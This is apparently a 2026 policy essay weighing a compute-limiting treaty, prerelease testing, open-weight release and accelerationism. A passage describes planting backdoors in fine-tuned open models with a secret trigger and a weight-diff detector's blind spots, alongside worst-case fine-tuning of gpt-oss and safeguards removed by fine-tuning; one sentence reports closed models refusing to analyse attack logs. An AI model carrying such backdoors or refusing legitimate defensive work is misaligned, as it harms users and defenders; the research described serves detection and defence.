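Another approach is to limit how much computing power labs spend on making models more capable. This requires defining which work counts toward the limit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting everything an AI company does would be simple and hard to evade, but would also restrict safety research. They exempt some work, but would rather count harmless projects by mistake than miss ones that speed up AI.

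### Checking chips, data centres and training runs

Neither the United States nor China would stop on the other's word. MIRI's plan relies on the fact that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors would work from the chips towards the training runs:

1. **Find the existing chips.** Governments would combine sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers, and could demand to inspect a suspected site.
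2. **Track new chips.** Inspectors would follow them from the factory, so that nobody could smuggle them to a secret site.
3. **Gather them in monitored data centres.** Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s anywhere else. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. **Check what the chips are doing.** Inspectors would need to tell whether a data centre was running existing models or training new ones. They would have physical access at first, and tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later take over some of the work.
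5. **Check each permitted training run.** For runs between the two limits, inspectors would confirm that the developer used only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

A government could still hide some chips. How much that matters depends on how fast they could train a model. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second and perhaps half that in real training, so

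training time in seconds = operations / (number of chips × 5 × 10^14)

| H100s | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 3 weeks | 63 years |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 8 months |

With 1,000 hidden chips, worth about $31 million, a government could break the upper limit in three weeks. The chips would need only a megawatt or two, about as much as many ordinary factories. But a run a thousand times larger than the limit would take them 63 years, and 100,000 chips would need well over 100 megawatts and be much harder to hide. So, at least for a while, inspectors could miss small clusters and still find the most dangerous projects. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, that thousandfold margin would be gone in a little over six years.

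The ban on research is therefore essential to the plan and also the hardest part to check, because a new algorithm can fit on a few pages. Scher and colleagues rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which they think practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument is weaker than it was in 2025, because METR judged in late 2026 that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, and inspectors cannot interview every copy of a model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once AI can do much of AI research, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need those controls from the start.

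Governments would also need to punish violations. The draft begins with diplomacy and economic sanctions and allows countries to escalate to other means of disrupting a project. A small country might give in to sanctions, but the treaty could not survive if the United States or China openly broke it. For those two countries, the treaty's main use is to warn each of them early if the other is racing.

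### Published weights

A treaty can restrict chips because each chip exists in a single place. But anyone can copy a file of model weights, and people not bound by the treaty can run the model and train it further.

Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, enough to hold GLM-5's 744 billion weights at one byte each. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored data centres could therefore run this open-weight model. It could also fine-tune it. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each word, so a billion words would take at most

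6 × 744 billion × 1 billion ≈ 4.5 × 10^21 operations

That is below the 10^22 at which monitoring starts, and sixteen chips could do it in about a week.

Fine-tuning GLM-5 on sixteen chips is unlikely to produce superintelligence, but each release of a stronger open-weight model raises the level of ability that inspectors can no longer control. Epoch AI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones. If governments signed a treaty with that gap, people outside it would start with roughly the models the leading labs had four months earlier. An effective treaty would have to stop the release of stronger weights, which would require national laws on publishing them. It would also have to come before someone published a model that could do AI research largely by itself.

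Open-weight developers could undermine a voluntary slowdown too. If the closed labs halved their speed and open-weight developers kept theirs, a four-month lag would disappear in eight months. It would probably take longer, because open-weight developers learn partly by distilling closed models and would have less to copy.

### Concentrated power and antitrust law

Critics also fear the power a treaty would create. Two governments would lead a council with authority over almost all large-scale computing, and officials would keep track of researchers, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse this authority, and propose narrow legal powers and transparency as protection. They argue that the race is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could put one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made.

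The reply is strong if superintelligence is close. If it is fifty years away, governments would have built a surveillance system long before they needed it, and officials rarely give up such powers voluntarily. So the case for a treaty does depend on timelines, and it would help to set a date for deciding whether to renew it.

A voluntary deal between companies would not need such a council, but it could break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). American courts generally want evidence of an actual agreement, and executives do not make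 one merely by expressing similar views. But a signed pledge to delay new models would be much better evidence, so the suit gives companies a reason to avoid making one.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Pachocki's proposal may carry less antitrust risk because, as Kaplan describes it, each lab would adopt the limits on its own. A treaty would largely avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying a law rather than conspiring with each other.

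### China and the September summit

China's government has shown some interest in talks. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). But Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the race, and that they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

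Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Washington in late September. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. The White House announced no limits on training and no inspections.

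An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. It also resembles the first stage of MIRI's plan, which focuses on transparency and building trust because arms control has usually developed that way. But Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 and did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. A similar delay would be far too long if the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right.

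China also has a reason to refuse Amodei's version of a slowdown. He wants to preserve America's lead and keep the export controls, so China would be agreeing to stay behind. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead under their treaty. That makes the treaty easier for China to sign, but an American president would find it harder to win support for it at home.

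## The case for closed models and tests before release

Many people who reject a treaty on training still want limits on publishing weights. They think developers should keep their strongest models on their own servers until tests show the weights are safe to publish. Their main argument is that a developer can fix a mistake in a closed model, but not in copies people have downloaded.

### What waiting is worth

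Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They accepted that open-sourcing had until then done more good than harm for most software and AI. But they expected the risks of open-sourcing some near-future models to outweigh the benefits, and thought developers should not open-source those models, at least initially.

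A developer that waits can still publish later, but people lose the benefits of open weights in the meantime. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × d × H > b × t

where p is the chance that the published weights would enable a disaster, d is the chance that the developer would discover this during the wait, H is the harm, b is the monthly benefit of having the weights public, and t is the number of months. If p is 1%, d is 50% and the wait is six months, H must exceed 1,200 times b. In other words, the disaster must be bad enough to cancel a century of the model's benefits. More spam or buggy code comes nowhere near that, but a pandemic that kills millions easily could. The argument therefore supports holding back only models that might contribute to a catastrophe.

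The formula also shows that waiting has no benefit if the developer learns nothing from it. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Canadian institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the example, a model that passes still has about a 0.5% chance of enabling a disaster. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) quotes Krueger and argues that developers must think through before release what attackers would do, because nobody can recall weights. Zhang has no AI company's interests to defend, but does not settle how much risk is acceptable.

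Amodei admitted the same weakness in early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people are using it. This is a reason to distrust tests, and it also supports offering a model as a closed service first, because the company can still watch how people use it and withdraw it.

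### Amodei's two fears and three measures

In July 2026 the success of Kimi K3 led the Trump administration to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models. Dozens of companies signed Nvidia's open letter opposing this, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed late, which left Anthropic as the only frontier lab that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban.

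Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they are useful to businesses, developers and researchers, who pay only for the computing needed to run them.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Open weights have little to do with this, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army and security ministry. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may add to these risks, because developers can't easily monitor or withdraw them. Banning American businesses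 from using Chinese models would address neither fear, since the ban would only restrict legitimate businesses, which are unlikely to include terrorists.

| Measure | Authoritarian states with stronger AI | Misuse by individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Main purpose: limits the models China can train | Indirect help: fewer strong models outside the reach of American law |
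| Action against large-scale distillation | Main purpose: stops China from making up for its lack of chips | Amodei claims no benefit, though it might also weaken some open-weight models |
| Mandatory tests for capable models, open and closed | Little help: a state can train in secret | Main purpose: finds dangerous abilities before release |

Only the tests directly affect whether a developer may publish its weights. Amodei says that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China's government would have to take part. He thinks it might, because AI-designed biological weapons would threaten China too. But the export controls he supports give China a reason to refuse both the tests and his plan for a slowdown.

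His second fear depends on how many people could carry out an attack. In the 2025 interview he described a model that would let an unskilled person do what now takes a doctorate in virology, raising the number of people capable of great destruction from tens of thousands to tens of millions. If one person in ten million would use that ability to kill, the expected number of attackers would rise from 0.005 among 50,000 capable people to five among 50 million. A filter on a closed service could therefore prevent most attacks even if a few experts could get round it.

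### Who would run the tests

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a testing scheme in its *Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. An independent evaluator would see each developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. Anthropic offers lawmakers several ways to block a dangerous model, including letting a government agency forbid its release or requiring the agency to persuade a court to block it.

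This is far more permissive than MIRI's treaty, which would forbid training at a tenth of the size where Anthropic's testing starts. Amodei has since gone further, proposing in November that the government should also be able to block training and use inside a company (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the scheme to the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for aircraft, and says that regulators should block or reverse the release of models that fail. The comparison works well for closed models, because a regulator could order Anthropic to switch off a faulty model, just as it can ground every aircraft of a faulty type. It couldn't switch off an open-weight model already copied to thousands of private computers, so it would have to rely almost entirely on the test before release.

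The rules would also have to treat safeguards differently for open and closed models. Under one of Anthropic's options, the agency could act if a model "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards active. That test is fair to a closed model, but for published weights, "as deployed" would have to mean the model without safeguards, because anyone can remove them.

Much of what testing before release would require doesn't exist yet. Anthropic concedes that there is no mature field of independent evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar proposal from OpenAI for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure the risks. Companies might also shop around for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign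 the best ones at random. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would require government approval for every private evaluator and let the government act whenever private evaluators fail.

### Theft, misuse and trust

Nvidia's letter argues that closed models aren't inherently safe, because they "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Techdirt (2026), a technology blog, quotes this passage and calls it a sharp point against Anthropic.

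Developers cannot recall stolen weights any more than published ones. Anthropic accepts this, and its framework would require developers to protect weights from outsiders and their own staff, and to hire people to try to break in. A closed model stolen by a government is still less widely dangerous than a published one, because the government would probably keep it secret. That would not address Amodei's main fear, but it would keep the model away from lone attackers.

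Customers can also misuse a closed model without stealing it. Tse and colleagues point out that some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, which can override the safeguards. The company can step in, though perhaps only after an attack.

The objection about trust is harder to answer, because outsiders usually have to take the developer's word for what a closed model does. Amodei's answer is to put evaluators inside each company, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But the public still can't see most of METR's best evidence from Anthropic, because the company redacted it. Such evaluators are better than nothing, but they don't replace thousands of independent researchers with their own copies of the weights.

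The power to withdraw a model can also hurt its legitimate users. When the US government pulled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*), ordinary customers lost it along with any attackers. Anyone who relies on a closed model has to trust both its owner and the government that regulates it.

### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

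Anthropic sells closed models, so it would gain if free competitors disappeared. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies support safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Techdirt adds that mandatory tests could become an expensive formality, and that a crackdown on distillation wouldn't improve safety, because tests would catch a dangerous ability however the model acquired it.

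The worry about cost is reasonable. If a full set of tests cost $5 million, it would take 0.5% of a $1 billion research budget but 10% of a $50 million one. Anthropic proposes exempting smaller developers, but this leaves a gap because a small company could publish a dangerous model untested. DeepSeek's R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations, would have been exempt if computing were the only criterion. Better algorithms will widen the gap by letting developers train equally dangerous models with less computing. Anthropic suggests that governments may eventually need a threshold based on capability. Governments could close most of the gap by requiring a cheap first test for every new model above some modest size, and the expensive tests only for models that score alarmingly high.

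On distillation, Techdirt is right about misuse but overlooks the main fear behind Amodei's call for a crackdown. Of the proposed measures, the crackdown would also most directly protect Anthropic from cheaper rivals. Someone who doesn't share Amodei's view of China could reject the crackdown and still support prerelease tests.

Anthropic's motives are hard to judge from outside, but it has backed some rules that would bind it. Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without them. A company of Anthropic's size can easily afford such tests, so the endorsement is only modest evidence of sincerity.

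Better evidence for the argument comes from Z.AI, which has the opposite interest because it publishes open-weight models. Under the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, developers should suspend a release if the model crosses a red line, such as one for biological threats. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. It did this voluntarily and decided for itself when the model was ready, so its process isn't a substitute for an outside test, but it is hard to explain as an attempt to suppress open models.

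### What a test would have to measure

Testers of an open-weight model have to examine what an attacker could turn it into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. The company trained the model to be as dangerous as possible, using biology tasks that involved web browsing, and hacking challenges in a coding environment. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" risk level. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to release gpt-oss.

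According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported such tests before release. Even these tests can't cover every way to alter a model. Combining five learning rates, five training lengths, four algorithms and ten sets of examples already gives 1,000 possible altered models, while an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to find one that works.

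The result should also be compared with what existing open-weight models can do. Suppose a model correctly answers 20% of a set of questions about producing dangerous viruses because it refuses most of them, but answers 70% after testers remove the refusals and add web search. The best open-weight model already available answers 66% after the same treatment. The 20% figure is the relevant one if the model is offered as a closed service with reliable safeguards, and the 70% figure if its weights are published. However, keeping the weights private would lower the best score available to attackers by only four percentage points.

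Those four points are one measure of the model's marginal risk, the harm its release adds beyond what people could already do. Marginal risk suits judgments about a single release but is poorly suited to a series of them, because, as Tse and colleagues warn, small increases can accumulate. If five developers in turn each added four points to the previous best, the score would reach 86%, yet every release would look harmless. A regulator could prevent this by also setting a fixed ceiling that no published model may exceed, whatever is already available.

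That ceiling should leave room for improvement after release, such as GPT-6 Astra's gain from better agent software. Only the developer of a closed model can test it again and restrict it.

Testers also have to decide which attackers to consider, since one skilled team can remove the safeguards for everyone else. Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker before testing, including their technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Otherwise, one company could declare a model safe because a novice failed to misuse it, while another rejected a similar model because a team of virologists succeeded.

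A model that fails tests before release needn't stay closed. Tse and colleagues would let the acceptable level of risk depend on society's defences, such as whether companies that make DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences. Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the training data. This filtering resists later fine-tuning much better than trained refusals do, but an attacker can supply the missing information through web search, so testers should also test the model with web search.

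## The case for open release

Supporters of open release want people outside a few companies to be able to run, study and change powerful AI models. Their best-known statement is the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published on 24 July 2026. Researchers, open-source campaigners and some governments also support open weights, for their own reasons.

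### What prompted the letter

The companies were trying to prevent a ban. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about innovation blocked both plans, but some of them had left by July 2026, when the release of Kimi K3 revived the idea of restrictions.

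The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times, describes OpenAI and Anthropic pressing for restrictions on Chinese rivals while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised against the restrictions. In his reply to the letter, Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban. The administration backed off. Its voluntary testing framework explicitly exempts open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

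OpenAI and Google signed over the first weekend. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the letter had 76 signatories by Monday. Microsoft closed the list after more than 270 had joined. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, appears in the final version of Nvidia's letter, but Anthropic does not.

### The signatories' argument

Much of the letter is about economics. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a start-up or university that can download one avoids that cost. When many companies can host and adapt the same model, they have to compete on price and service. Customers who hold their own copy don't depend on a single provider. A writer who is neutral on the issue argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user.

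This part of the case has little bearing on the very strongest models. The signatories themselves advise organisations to use cheap, specialised models for most work and save frontier models for "genuine frontier problems". If most of the economic benefit comes from ordinary models, a government could delay a few exceptional ones for testing and lose little of that benefit.

The signatories' argument about safety applies more directly to the frontier. They say that relying on a few closed models, whose faults outsiders may not notice, creates single points of failure. With open weights, many researchers can look for flaws and develop safeguards, and defenders can run models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face did this after it was attacked and closed models refused to analyse the logs.

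They also admit that weights are "beyond the original developer's control" after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights, and want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Such protections are a weak answer to the problem they describe, because a government that waits for an attack can block the next release but can't withdraw the model the attacker used.

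Astral Codex Ten offers a better defence of waiting. It argues that AI would make bioterrorists twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack would probably be small, and governments would react strongly to it. It concedes that AI might improve too fast for a small attack to come first. The defence also holds only if the models already public when that attack happens could not cause a much larger disaster.

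The signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They don't say when a restriction would no longer be premature, or whether developers should have to test a model before publishing it. So many signed probably in part because the letter is vague on these points. OpenAI, for example, signed it while calling for a national framework for AI.

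### Distillation and the signatories' interests

The letter also defends distillation, which surprised Willison in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). That week Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model. The signatories call distillation a normal way to improve and test models, and want targeted laws and contracts to deal with unlawful copying. Kratsios made nearly the same distinction, accepting distillation as a way to make smaller models but not "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

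Extreme cases are easy to tell apart. One company might put 10,000 questions to a closed model through its own account and use the answers to train a small customer-service model. Another might use the same technique to build a rival, asking 100 million questions through thousands of fake accounts. Neither Kratsios nor the signatories say how much copying is too much.

*Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) also describes a financial problem. Volunteers can build open-source software by giving their time, but training a model also takes a lot of hardware and energy. If the accusations of distillation are true, open developers are relying on closed companies to pay much of that cost. In that case, if competition ruined the closed companies, open developers would have less to copy.

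Artzi is also frank about motives. A Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, he says that academics, himself included, support open models because their research depends on them. Nvidia gains when many companies train and run models, especially if none of them is big enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that cheap open models could reduce their profits. Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they sell mostly closed models, but this is limited evidence of conviction because the letter does not commit anyone to publishing a model.

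### Research that needs weights

Independent researchers founded the non-profit EleutherAI in 2020 because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights, and they thought this was holding back research on the model's abilities, limits and biases. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman told the US Senate that the group released three models over the next two years, each the largest open-source language model in the world at the time.

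In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) explain why paid access isn't enough. A company can change a closed model without telling anyone. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scores on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between each model's March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has retired both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the tests on them.

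A closed service may also include hidden instructions, filters and web search, so a researcher can't tell whether an answer came from the model or from the software around it. The service usually returns only text, without the probabilities the model assigned to its words. A doctor who wants to know how confident a model is in its first diagnosis needs those probabilities, and asking the model to state them is unreliable.

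| What researchers want to know | Closed model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Whether any model can do a task | Enough | Enough |
| How well a particular model performs | Enough only if the company keeps a fixed version available | Enough |
| Which parts inside a model produce a behaviour | Not enough | Sometimes enough, but may also require training data or code |

The last row describes mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by examining its weights and internal calculations. A closed lab can do this work on its own models, but outsiders cannot check it or pursue questions the lab would rather ignore.

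These are good reasons to publish some models, but they don't require developers to publish the strongest ones immediately. Researchers can study many questions on a small or year-old model, though they would still miss some things. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a model's internal workings can change abruptly with more training, and that results from weaker models may not apply to stronger ones. Developers could compromise by publishing weights after a delay and letting vetted researchers examine the newest models earlier, but companies would then choose who gets to criticise them.

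### How far the comparison with software holds

The letter's main precedent is open-source software. Its signatories recall that in the 1980s many people believed software would advance only if companies kept tight control over their code. Open-source programs now support most of the internet, and the signatories say this showed transparency "can be more secure than obscurity".

Users can't check and correct an open-weight model by reading it, as they can with open-source software. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes open weights as the finished artefact without the blueprint. If an open-source program accidentally lets anyone log in with an empty password, a user can find the faulty line, correct it and send the correction to the maintainers, and other people can read the new line to confirm that it works. If a downloaded AI model writes programs with the same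 fault, but only when the request mentions a certain bank, there is no faulty line in the model to correct, because the behaviour comes from a very large number of weights acting together. Users can fine-tune the model to behave better, but they cannot read the new weights to check that the fault is gone.

Downloaded models also don't receive fixes unless their users install them. Open-source software has the same problem, since many people run outdated programs. But someone with a faulty web server normally wants the fix, while someone using a model to plan an attack wants to keep the version that helps. Updates can therefore protect honest users from a model's mistakes but do little to prevent deliberate misuse.

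Defenders of open weights can reply that software tools may find patterns in weights that people can't read, and that outsiders can't do this with a closed model. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) provides some evidence. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and can later trigger with a secret phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase will probably never see the behaviour.

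Bulut fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Gemma 3 270M, more than 1,400 times, and planted backdoors in some of the copies. With the main backdoor, the secret phrase made the model write code that sent its web requests to the wrong address, one ending in "invalid" instead of "test". Bulut's method for finding it works as follows:

1. A script subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights.
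2. It calculates which words the difference affects most and lists them on a single page. One page showed that, where the model was about to write "test", the fine-tuning favoured "invalid". None of 22 clean models used for comparison showed this change.
3. A language model reads the page along with a short account of what the fine-tuning was meant to do, and flags any other change that could be a security risk.

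It flagged 40 of the 47 models with the main backdoor and 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut removed the lines that showed the backdoor, it flagged none of the 47, so it was using evidence from the weights.

Suppose one in a thousand fine-tuned models on a public website had such a backdoor. At these rates, someone who checked 100,000 models would catch about 85 of the 100 backdoors and also flag about 2,200 clean models. The check could still be useful, because the page shows which words look suspicious and a person can then test them.

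The method has serious limits. It found none of 48 backdoors in models fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds a small set of extra numbers to a model. It also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address, and Bulut didn't test it against an attacker who knew how it worked. A simpler check ran the original and fine-tuned models on six examples and compared the words each was likely to write. Using that comparison, the language model flagged 46 of the 47. But even this check needs the models' word probabilities, which closed services often withhold.

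A bigger limit is that the method needs an original model that the user already trusts. According to Axios, American officials have considered publicising possible backdoors in Chinese models. Bulut's method could reveal what someone had added to Kimi K3 after its release, but not what Moonshot might have put there before. So access to weights allows some security checks that outsiders can't make on closed models, but those checks are far less thorough than reading source code.

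### What weights leave out

The Open Source Initiative supports open weights but thinks developers should publish more, as its stricter standard requires. It says that open weights allow only limited modification, and that without the training data or code nobody can fully investigate why a model gave a particular answer. Its July response to the reported restrictions, *Openness Made All of This Possible*, agreed that a more mindful approach to releases was sensible but warned the government to consider the downsides of restrictions.

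Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) gives examples of research that needed more than a model's weights. In one, researchers at Arb Research and several universities used the training data and intermediate versions of Ai2's Olmo 3 to study whether models had already seen the questions in standard tests. They showed that paraphrased copies of the questions in the training data can make progress look greater than it is. This also matters for forecasts of AGI, many of which rely on such tests. Ai2 has an interest in promoting its own approach, but the researchers could not have done this study with the weights alone.

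Governments and companies that fear depending on a foreign supplier have reason to want open models, because they can keep running a downloaded model on their own machines if its developer goes bankrupt or another government cuts off access. Tse and colleagues add that these users can adapt the model to local languages and use it without a reliable internet connection.

Both the United States and China have given other countries reason to worry about losing access to AI models. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that while Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese models, Beijing was considering limits on exports of AI technology, including open-weight models. A week earlier, Xi Jinping had presented China as a champion of openness at a conference in Shanghai (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). If a hospital in Brazil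 had downloaded Kimi K3, it could have kept using it whatever either government decided, but it might not have been able to get the next version.

*Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for fully open models under an organisation's own control, calls this a "dead end". An organisation can keep fine-tuning its last copy, but it may lack the materials to rebuild the model with different data or a different design. A supplier's policy can change quickly, as Meta's did when it launched a closed model after years of publishing Llama. A country that wants lasting independence therefore needs training data, training code and enough chips to make new models, far more than any open-weight release provides.

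## The case for faster development

Accelerationists think faster AI development is on balance good and that attempts to slow it do more harm than good. They give three main reasons: delay leads to more deaths and less wealth, it lets China get ahead, and it requires a central authority that would be more dangerous than AI. Someone can accept one of these reasons and reject the others.

### Andreessen's manifesto and effective accelerationism

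The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm a16z invests in technology companies, published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. The manifesto defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", in a passage quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project. Andreessen argues that slowing AI down will kill people, because AI could prevent many common causes of death, such as car crashes and pandemics. He calls those deaths "a form of murder", according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*. He also expects markets and technology to keep raising living standards, and thinks the world could support 50 billion people (Jones, 2023).

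The argument that delaying AI amounts to murder would also condemn drug trials. Trials delay cures, and some patients die waiting, but untested drugs kill people too. Whether a delay leads to more deaths overall depends on what it prevents.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos and based his argument on physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He says matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use more energy. Living things do this well, intelligent ones do it better, and capitalism does it for a whole civilisation by moving resources to the organisations that use them best. Verdon wants to follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up. But even if the universe tends towards such a future, that doesn't make it good. One reader illustrated the problem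 with a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the ecosystem.

Verdon's argument about variety is better. He cites Fisher's theorem from genetics, that average fitness rises faster in more varied populations. Suppose an industry has two equally large groups of firms, and each year one group stays the same size while the other triples. The industry doubles in the first year, then grows 2.5-fold in the second, because the fast group now makes up three quarters of it. If the groups grew 1.9-fold and 2.1-fold instead, the industry would still double in the first year but grow only 2.005-fold in the second. Verdon thinks regulators suppress this variety to make the economy easier to control, and that they rely on models too simple to predict the results.

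However, selection works only if some firms survive their mistakes. It doesn't protect against a failure that kills everyone at once, which is what treaty advocates fear. Verdon, who calls himself a post-humanist, is less troubled by this than most people would be because he has no particular attachment to biological life.

### What a year's delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose superintelligence would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived. Launching it a year earlier would save 62 million people, but any extra risk of extinction would threaten all 8.3 billion people alive. The gain and the expected loss are equal when

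added chance of extinction = deaths avoided / lives at stake = 62 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.75%

An extra year of safety work before launch would save more lives on average than launching without it if the work cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, but fewer if it cut the chance by half a point. The threshold depends on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Added risk that cancels the gain from a year |
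|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths, and only people alive now count | 0.75% |
| AI prevents only a tenth of deaths, and only people alive now count | 0.075% |
| AI ends all deaths, and 100 billion future people also count | 0.06% |
| As in the row above, but AI also removes a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes | 0.16% |

Whether delaying AI is worthwhile usually depends on whether future people count. In 2024, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put the chance of an outcome like extinction at 8% or 9%. If the figure is 8% and only people alive now matter, a one-year delay has to remove about a tenth of the risk to be worthwhile. If 100 billion future people matter too, removing less than a hundredth is enough, and with a trillion the threshold is about ten times lower.

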